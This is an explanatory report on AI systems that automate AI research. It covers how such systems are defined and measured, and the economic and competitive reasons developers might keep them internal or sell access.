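# AI That Automates AI Research: Who Gets Access, How Competition Shapes the Choice, and How It Could Be Governed

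## AI that can do AI research, and the ways access to it can be granted

Research-automating AI can do a substantial share of the work of building better AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already hand much of their programming and some of their research to such systems. A developer that has just trained a new one must decide who may use it. Selling access brings in money the developer needs for more chips, but the buyers may include rivals, who can use the model to build their own next models faster. The developer can instead limit the model to a few partners, or keep it inside the company and use it to build its successor. That choice also affects how much outsiders can learn about what the system can do.

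### The work of building a model

Work on a new frontier model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a different way of rewarding good answers. Researchers turn an idea into code and try it in a small experiment, since a full-size trial would cost too much. The ideas that do well go into a training run, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Researchers then evaluate the new model to find out what it can do and whether it is safe to use, and they draw on the results for the next round of ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next).

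A developer needs compute, the processing capacity of its chips, for nearly every step of its work, including experiments, training runs and answering customers. Automated researchers, unlike human ones, also run on chips, which leaves less compute for their experiments. A developer short of compute therefore has to divide it between customers and research, and then divide the research share between AI workers and experiments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine two delays that remain however clever the researchers are: training a system from scratch takes months, and better algorithms often require experiments that use a lot of compute. They think workarounds are possible.

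Automating one part of the work has a limited effect if the other parts stay slow. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 3.6 times faster, and even making that 80% instantaneous makes the whole only five times faster. When Anthropic's model Claude began to write most of the company's code, human review of the code became the new bottleneck.

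### A strict definition and a loose one

Researchers disagree about how much AI research a system must be able to do to count as automating it. The usual acronym, ASARA ("AI systems for AI R&D automation"), comes from Daniel Eth, whose strict definition requires that the system can substitute for any remote research worker at a company advancing the state of the art. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote Eth's definition but gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a looser one to avoid leading them. It requires only that a system can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models".

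OpenAI's coding agents, models that carry out many-step tasks on a computer by themselves, meet the loose definition but fail the strict one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's own estimates. In October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. That is clearly a meaningful contribution. But the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. At that rate, OpenAI could not replace the engineers who write this software with agents. Because the strict definition covers *any* remote worker, a system's weakest skill decides whether it passes, even if the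 system can do nine-tenths of the work.

A good code-completion tool arguably meets the loose definition, so some developers and forecasters use other milestones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern" that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much more demanding milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than have the best human team in the world with no AI. They expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.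 People who disagree about whether research-automating AI exists yet often have different milestones in mind.

### Three stages

Seventeen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described much the same route to full automation. In the first stage, AI makes human researchers faster, but people still have to check its work. In the second, AI handles whole sub-tasks on its own while people set the overall direction. In the third, AI runs the full research loop, from the idea through the experiment to the next idea. One professor predicted that at this point "the human will become the bottleneck". The boundaries between stages are blurry. The first two differ more in who runs the sub-task than in speed, since one interviewee expected coding to go five times faster in the first stage and three to five times faster in the second.

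An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 came close to the full research loop within narrow bounds. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was scored as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it, over 800 hours of combined working time and with roughly $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and much AI research has no such score. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

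This is why so much of the debate is about ideas rather than execution. Fifteen of the interviewees drew that distinction, often expecting ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was validation, meaning picking out the few good ideas from the thousands a model can produce. Anthropic has tested something close to this skill. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, to the human's choice 64% of the time. Because the researcher had made a mistake in every one of these cases, the result is weak evidence about who has better judgment overall. On 127 other moments, where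 the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### Time horizons and the state of capability

The most widely cited yardstick for progress along this route is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve in which the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone, and agents typically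 finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has lately doubled about every four months. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that calls for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. METR (2026) was uncertain whether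 Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest Claude model that month, could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

A model with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily do any two days of a researcher's work. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of regular staff, and its tasks are cleaner than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap must come from the kind of task, since office work depends on context that an agent may lack. The gap is therefore good evidence against using the chart to forecast what an agent can do in an office job, but poor evidence that METR measured its own tasks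 wrongly. Doublings of the horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better successors, which then build better ones themselves, with little or no human work. Field and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1966 introduced the "intelligence explosion", a runaway version of the process. A weak form already exists wherever a developer uses its current model to help build the next one under human direction. The full form requires a system that can design and develop its own successor. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable.

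Whether such a loop accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research. Suppose the stock of chips stays fixed and all the gains come from better software. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up progress, but the easy improvements are found first, which slows it down. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last if *r* is above one, and takes longer if *r* is below one. Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence on past algorithms that the feedback could be strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, even without more chips. A developer that keeps research-automating AI to itself may therefore gain a growing lead, which makes the decision about access different from that for other valuable software.

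### Who can have access, and on what terms

Most outside users reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API) or an app. They send requests to machines that the developer controls and receive only the answers. The table lists types of access from narrowest to widest.

| Who has access | What they can do | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| One team in the company | Use the model on the company's own code, experiments and compute | All use of the model |
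| The whole company | The same, across every project | Access for any person or team, though staff who leave take their knowledge along |
| Outside evaluators | Test the model and publish findings within agreed limits | Access and, if the contract allows, parts of what they publish |
| Government | Test the model, or use it for public work | Access, unless the law requires it or the government holds its own copy |
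| Selected partners | Use the model for agreed purposes | Access, but not the results partners already have |
| Paying customers | Send any request that the terms and filters allow | Accounts, features or the whole product, but not past answers |
| Everyone, through open weights | Download the parameters, run them on their own hardware, retrain them and strip out safeguards | Nothing, once copies are in circulation |

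The first two rows cover internal use, which much of the literature calls internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it, and notes that the internal system may differ from the one on sale in its safeguards and permissions. Staff also have the chips to act on what the model proposes, whereas customers who buy access get ideas and code and must find the compute for experiments elsewhere. "Internal" can mislead, though, because the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues generally meant that a developer would withhold a model from the public, not necessarily from government agencies.

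Evaluators' access varies widely by contract. METR tested Mythos 5.2 using the API and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal material. Anthropic redacted from that assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

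A developer can also release a weaker model than the one it uses internally. The release gap is the difference, in capability or in time, between its best internal model and its best public one. One way to make the weaker model is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the student's parameters until its probabilities come close to the teacher's. The student can be much smaller and cheaper to run. One interviewee expected developers to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

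Rivals can also distill a model. They usually see only its text, not the probabilities, so they send it many requests and train their own model on the answers. The copy tends to be worse than the original and does not come with the developer's chips or unpublished methods, but it can still save a rival much of the work of finding out how to produce such answers. A customer can also use the purchased model directly for AI research, without copying it. Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, capping requests and closing suspicious accounts, but a rival that has already collected answers can keep training on them.

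## The view that developers will keep these systems for themselves

Many AI researchers expect developers to keep research-automating AI mostly to themselves. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 they had invited. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked them to suppose that AI could significantly accelerate AI research, and to say whether organizations would release such systems or keep them internal.

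### How many researchers expect it

The study gives two different counts of the people who held this view. According to its abstract, 17 of the 25 expected AI with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use at AI companies or governments". The detailed results count only the 20 people who took a clear enough position. Ten of them expected developers to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company, since Meta, for instance, had a culture of open release and OpenAI did not.

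The abstract's looser wording probably explains most of the difference. Someone who expects a developer to sell a weaker version and keep the best one can agree that the best systems will be "increasingly reserved" for insiders. But only ten people expected internal use and six had mixed views, so at least one of the 17 must have expected release or given no clear answer. Field and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. Ten out of 20 is the better figure for the prediction that developers will keep these models internal, and 17 out of 25 is better for the weaker claim that more and more will stay out of public view.

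Both numbers are poor estimates of what AI researchers in general think. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts and recommendations. The rest had written about topics such as recursive self-improvement or were connected with workshops close to it, so people who take the subject seriously were more likely to be in the sample, although the interviewers did ask for names of people who might disagree. Most of those invited never took part, and only 20 participants gave clear answers, so one person's answer changes the result by five percentage points. Claude classified the answers as "internal", "conditional" or "public", one transcript at a time. Severin Field drew up the list of reasons alone, with no second coder to check whether another reader would have found the same ones.

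The study's loose definition of research-automating AI also makes it somewhat unclear what the interviewees had in mind. Those who predicted secrecy were presumably thinking of systems more capable than the coding assistants of 2025, but they may not all have been thinking of the same kind of system.

The reasons are more useful than the headcount. The table gives the number of transcripts in which each one came up.

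| Expected outcome | Reason | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Kept internal | Release would speed up competitors | 12 |
| Kept internal | Scarce compute is worth more in research | 10 |
| Kept internal | Release lets the capability spread, through copying or misuse | 6 |
| Released | Developers need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Released | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Released | Some companies' business model or culture favors openness | 6 |
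| Released | Outside customers have uses the developer would never find | 4 |
| Released | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

People mentioned reasons for keeping the systems internal 28 times and reasons for release 30 times, so the lean toward internal use does not come from more mentions of arguments for it. One person could give reasons on both sides without finding all of them decisive. Two of the reasons for release, leaked secrets and government compulsion, could apply even if a developer wanted to keep its system to itself. One researcher at a frontier developer thought that if a company tried to do that, "the FBI would raid them".

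### Helping competitors

A developer that sells research-automating AI to a rival gives up part of its lead in return for a fee. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, asked, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" It pointed to Google, where AI already generated over a quarter of new code and engineers used an internal-only assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. That example is weaker than it looks, because the assistant had learned from private code, which gave Google a reason to keep it internal whatever its rivals were doing.

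Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that automating scarce expertise brings advantages "too valuable to forego". They add that staff can let an internal model read the company's code, write experimental code and start training runs. This access makes internal use more valuable, but it doesn't make a sale to a rival harmless, because the rival can connect the model to its own code and chips.

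How much selling a rival access to a model weakens the seller's lead depends on what the rival could have done without it. A rival whose own model is just as good gains little from the sale. A rival with nothing comparable can fall back on open-weight models, which are not far behind. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, they had lagged the best closed models by about four months since January. By that figure, refusing to sell denies rivals a few months of progress, which matters a great deal only if AI research is moving very fast. But four months is a poor guide to how long a withheld model would stay ahead. The lag might well grow if leading developers stopped selling, because others could no longer study their best models or train on the answers.

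People who expect automated AI research to speed up further research see much greater harm in helping a rival. One interviewee, who had worked at a frontier developer, feared that the first company to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of the field. Anthropic's business plans also seem to depend on automated research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the core business plan in the company's IPO prospectus as "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement. He writes that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If Anthropic believes this, helping a rival close the loop first would be one of the worst business decisions it could make. But according to the same prospectus, Anthropic earns billions of dollars a quarter by selling access to its models, and some of its customers are competitors.

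### Copying and theft

Six interviewees thought developers would hold models back to stop the capability from spreading. The worry was partly that others would not use it responsibly and partly that rivals would distill the models. Distillation does more lasting damage than rivals' ordinary use of a model because they keep the copy after their accounts are closed.

One participant expected developers to sell only cheaper models distilled from an unreleased one, because the large model would be uneconomical to serve and selling it "risks distillation". A rival could still train on the public model's answers, but it would be learning from a model that is itself a distilled copy of the stronger one. The risk of distillation is therefore a good reason to hold back the strongest model but a weak reason to sell nothing.

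Secrecy also does not stop anyone from stealing a model's parameters, and may encourage theft. As AI Frontiers pointed out, an adversary that waits for each public release stays behind, so one that wants to catch up has to steal the internal models. The commentary listed several security lapses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2 on a scale from the think tank RAND, on which level 5 is meant to hold off the most capable attackers.

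Three interviewees doubted that any developer could keep such an advantage for long, because of espionage, staff who change employers, and rivals who make the same discovery independently. They may be right about the long run, but a developer that expects each generation of models to help build the next may still think a few months of secrecy worthwhile.

### Scarce compute

Even a developer with no rivals would have a reason to limit sales, because chips used to serve customers can't be used to run experiments. Ten interviewees thought this trade-off would push developers toward internal use. The trade-off only matters if chips are scarce.

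AI developers were short of compute in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put that year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and reported that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply. Anthropic's prospectus lists a shortfall of compute as a significant risk and, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), warns that the company's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors and could put their own needs first. The market-research site Sacra reported that Anthropic attributed the fall in its third-quarter margins mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute it had to buy.

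But a developer can still get more compute during an industry-wide shortage by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half, which leaves a lot for them to buy away from others. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), which studied Anthropic's expansion, argues that money is not the immediate obstacle either. Over a few years, then, scarcity mostly means that compute has a higher price, and selling access is one way to pay it. But a developer can't add many chips within a few weeks or months, which is often how long it has to decide what to do with a new model.

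### How developers divide compute now

Anthropic put about 60% of its 2025 compute spending into research and 40% into serving customers, according to an Epoch AI estimate based on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Epoch counts the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training its models as research compute. Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion and its gross margin was 40%, which implies that running models for customers cost $2.7 billion. These figures came from late-year projections, not audited accounts, and the $2.7 billion is too high if the cost of serving customers included anything besides compute.

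Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI found that these runs used a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company at the frontier has many plausible directions to pursue and has to run experiments to find out which ones work. Those experiments compete with customers for chips every day, which strengthens the case for keeping a research-automating system in-house. If developers needed their chips mainly for one big training run a year, they could use them to serve customers the rest of the time.

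The totals have since grown so much that the 2025 split may be out of date. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic made the allocation of compute one of three things it reports about its own progress. The split offers a partial test of the withholding view. If automated research makes chips more valuable inside the company, the share of compute used for research should rise as the systems improve, even if the developer announces nothing.

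### The choice as a comparison

All of these considerations fit into one inequality. For a given amount of compute, release pays if

*R* + *G* > *V* + *H*

where *R* is the revenue from using that compute to serve customers, *G* is the other gains from release (such as investors' confidence), *V* is the value of the research the same compute could have done, and *H* is the cost of helping rivals, whether they use the model directly or copy it.

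One interviewee, a former researcher at a frontier developer, guessed at *V*, suggesting that $100,000 of compute "might be worth $1,000,000" in researchers' salaries. The ratio is not absurd. In Anthropic's experiment with automated safety research, the agents worked for 800 hours in total on about $18,000 of compute. If an hour of their work replaced an hour of a researcher's, at an assumed $250 an hour, they did $200,000 of labor, about eleven times the cost of the compute. However, the problem in that experiment had a clear score, which suits agents unusually well.

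Anthropic's accounts give a range for *R*. Forlini reported that the company had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $207,000 of revenue for each $100,000 of compute. This understates what customers pay for the compute that serves them, because the $5.6 billion also includes research. If 40% of the compute went to customers, as in 2025, each $100,000 spent on serving them earned about $520,000.

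Research is worth more in both cases. With *V* at $1,000,000, the other gains from release would have to be worth at least $480,000 for every $100,000 of compute, and more if release also helps rivals. Taken at face value, this is a strong argument for keeping the system internal.

### Why falling returns weaken the conclusion

The weak point is the $1,000,000 figure, which is what the same work would cost if people did it. That cost is a fair measure of the work's value only for a small addition to the research staff. A company hires researchers for as long as it thinks the next one is worth the salary, so a few more are probably worth roughly what they cost. A hundred times as many would not necessarily be worth their cost, because they would run out of good ideas to test or chips to test them on.

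Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt. The pace of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *K* is the compute available for experiments. Multiplying labor by ten while experiments stay the same makes progress about 3.5 times faster (10^0.55), not ten times. Each further unit of labor also adds less than the one before. Its value falls in proportion to *L*^−0.45, which gives the following figures if the first $100,000 of compute does research worth $1,000,000.

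| Total research labor, compared with the start | Research value of the next $100,000 of compute |
|---|---|
| Same | $1,000,000 |
| 2 times | $732,000 |
| 4 times | $536,000 |
| 10 times | $355,000 |
| 33 times | $207,000 |

If customers pay $520,000 for the use of that compute, the developer should start serving them once its AI workers have raised total research labor a little more than fourfold. If they pay only $207,000, it should wait until labor has grown about 33-fold. Both thresholds leave out *G* and *H*. Any loss from helping rivals would raise them, and any other gain from release would lower them. So even a developer that cares only about money has reason to divide its chips between research and customers so that the last chip earns as much in either use. The interviewee's example shows why the first chips should go to research, but not that all of them should.

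Defenders of the withholding view can fairly reply that the table holds compute for experiments fixed. In the same model, ten times as much labor makes each additional chip for experiments about 3.5 times as valuable, because there are far more ideas to test. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. Because the model's two exponents add up to one, doubling both labor and compute for experiments doubles the pace of progress, with no diminishing returns. A developer whose researchers are nearly all AI can increase both by moving chips from customers to research, since both run on chips.

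The compute argument is weakest for the partly automated research of 2026 and gets stronger as the systems approach the strict definition. As long as people must choose the problems or check the results, more chips cannot replace their work, and each addition of compute will help less. A system that could do everything would remove that limit, although ideas might still get harder to find and long training runs would still take months.

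It also does little to show *which* model customers should get. A developer can serve them with an older or smaller one, which takes fewer chips, and keep the best for its own research. *R* should then include only the extra revenue from offering the best model. Suppose that $100,000 of compute earns $207,000 with the best model and would earn $160,000 with a weaker one. Releasing the best model adds just $47,000 and exposes the developer's strongest system to use and copying by rivals. This is the most convincing form of the withholding view, and it fits the six mixed answers in the interviews as well as the ten that predicted internal use. But the $160,000 depends on customers having no better option. If a competitor sells a stronger model, the weaker one may earn very little.

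## The view that developers will sell or share them

Anthropic and OpenAI spend, or have promised to spend, far more than they earn, which is the main reason to expect them to keep selling their best models, including models that can do AI research. One startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 thought people overestimated the chance that developers would keep their models secret, because developers "need to raise another $20 billion every year", a sum that has since grown much larger, and must show investors growing revenue.

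### The bills that sales have to cover

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. This total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of other compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic can't meet these commitments unless its revenue keeps growing fast or investors supply the difference.

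A short break in sales would not ruin Anthropic. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of expenses at that quarter's level with no revenue. But You found that its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, compute alone would use up the money within 15 months. So Anthropic could afford to hold back its newest model for a few months, especially while it still sold older ones, but it could hardly stop selling good models altogether.

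OpenAI relies on investors even while it sells. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion. Customers therefore paid a little under half of its costs. If it stopped selling and kept the same chips and staff, investors would have to cover about $21 billion a quarter instead of $11 billion. Rising sales had just begun to help, with the loss falling from 150% of revenue to 109% in one quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

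Older models might bring in less money than new ones. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an interview summarized in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* that customers switch immediately when a new Opus model comes out. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links OpenAI's faster growth to demand for its more recent models and its enterprise products. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to people disliking several versions of Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. But a company that needs revenue doesn't necessarily give customers first claim on its chips. Rao also said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if that makes customers harder to serve.

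Anthropic's investors also cannot simply vote for more sales. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and a trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board. But investors can refuse to buy new shares, and a company with these commitments has to take that seriously. In Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Mowshowitz, however, thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

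### Developers with another source of income

The argument that developers need the revenue is much weaker for Google and Meta, which can pay for AI research with advertising income. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* calls the AI efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, "profit-insensitive". Some of the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues thought that a lab inside a larger technology company might have more freedom to keep its systems internal. If the need for revenue were the only reason to release AI systems, these companies should be the first to stop releasing them.

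A company that doesn't need to profit from AI can afford to sell it cheaply or give it away. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimated a model of how owners decide how open to make their AI models and how outside developers choose among them. The short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so the owners must have had longer-term aims. The study infers those aims from the owners' choices, and it covers ordinary models, not ones that automate AI research. A company might share its ordinary models to attract developers and still keep the ones that automate research to itself.

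Google and Meta also have other uses for their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the two companies owned roughly a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their frontier labs probably used less than half of it. The rest went to cloud customers and other internal work. Google researchers who want more chips must compete with businesses that already earn money from them. Giving those chips to researchers means forgoing revenue, but it doesn't force Google to sell its best model. If Google releases it anyway, competition for customers is a more likely reason than a shortage of cash.

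### Customers who can go elsewhere

If a developer withholds its best model, its customers can buy a rival's. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) connects with new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%, eliminating its lead in growth within a quarter. But customers were not deserting Anthropic, which still added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, compared with about $3.3 billion for OpenAI. The growth rates are therefore weaker evidence of customers switching than they appear. The two companies also count revenue differently, since Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners and OpenAI, for some channels, counts only its own share.

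Customers lost by withholding a model would also fund rivals' research. Suppose Anthropic withheld its best model and lost a third of its third-quarter revenue to competitors. Those competitors would take in $5.7 billion more each quarter, and if they spent 58% of that on compute, the same share of revenue as Anthropic, they could buy an extra $3.3 billion of compute. People who expect withholding usually count the help a rival gets from using a purchased model. They should also count the chips the rival could buy with its new customers' money. In the inequality *R* + *G* > *V* + *H*, denying rivals that money is part of *G*, the other gains from release.

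But competition also makes each sale worth less. Big Technology argues that five, six or seven developers may now share the frontier, and that this many competitors will drive down the value of the best models for anyone who sells them by the request. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* also expects intense competition among sellers, with much of the profit going to hardware makers and businesses that use the models. Lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

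According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue per $100,000 of compute spending fell by about a sixth, to $172,000, over the same period. In the model of research labor that Tadepalli uses, this drop makes research the better use of chips for longer, again assuming that the first $100,000 of compute does research worth $1,000,000. Serving customers would become the better use only once AI had raised research labor about 50-fold, instead of 33-fold. Expensive short-term compute caused most of the drop in revenue, so the drop may not last. Still, a price war could make a developer less willing to sell, even though it would lose its customers by stopping.

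### What outsiders can do with a model

AI developers know little about most of the fields in which people could use their models. A drug company, for example, has laboratory results, staff who can run trials and experience with regulators, which a developer would need years to acquire. One researcher at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that AI companies had "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because they have far less expertise "in every other field apart from AI". Anthropic also has too many business customers to take over all their work by itself. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 of its customers each generated at least $100,000 of revenue.

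Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug company can earn $800,000 from what a model does on $100,000 of compute, and that the developer would earn only $150,000 from designing drugs itself. If the developer's own AI research on the same compute is worth $400,000, any price between $400,000 and $800,000 leaves both better off. If the research is worth $1,000,000, no price would benefit both. So a sale can benefit both only if the customer's work is worth more than the developer's research, even when the customer is better at that work than the developer would be.

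Customers can also help a model improve. If a model is never used in a hospital or a law firm, its developer has no record of the mistakes it would make there, and simulated cases may not replace that record. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers report separately how much of the compute they use to serve customers also feeds back into training. A developer that reserved its models for AI research would lose this data, although it could still get much of it by selling a weaker model.

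These arguments support selling help with medicine or accounting more than selling help with AI research, the field developers know best. Some uses of AI also become less valuable as more people have them. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* compares AI to an advantage in financial trading, where two firms that find the same mispriced asset shrink the total profit by competing for it. A developer with such an advantage might do better to trade on its own account. This is plausible for markets, where profit depends on knowing something that others don't, but less so for medicine, where a second company can use the same model to work on a different disease.

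### How long a secret would last

A developer gains little by withholding a model if rivals soon have an equally good one, through leaks or their own research. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that many other companies might have models in the same class as its Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months. At the recent growth rate of time horizons, a model with that lead could complete tasks about three to eight times as long as its rivals could. A lead of 6 to 12 months is short by the standards of most industries, but long enough to build at least one more model.

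Anthropic also acts as if it still has secrets worth keeping. It told METR that its redactions to the outside assessment of its research were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions would make little sense if rivals already knew most of that information.

Smaller developers' current success in keeping up doesn't show that withholding the best models would fail, even though it seems to support the view that secrets leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and suggests distillation and talent as possible explanations for how such companies stay in the race. Of the two, only talent would still help followers much if the leaders stopped selling their best models.

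Even if secrets leak, a developer can use its system privately until rivals catch up, then start selling it. It loses only the extra revenue the system would have earned in that time, so leakage is a fairly weak reason to sell sooner.

### Weaker, later or narrower versions

Many people therefore expect developers to keep their best models to themselves and sell something less. Whitfill argues in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* that if a developer released its best model in full, a fast follower could buy access to one generation, use it to build the next and take the lead without paying for any of the earlier generations. He doubts that the seller could prevent this, legally or technically. He thinks developers are more likely to use their best model internally and sell less capable general models, highly capable but narrow ones, or products made with AI. Mills reports that people inside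 Anthropic and OpenAI are debating a similar plan for safety reasons, in which the strongest models would stay inside and outsiders would get products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

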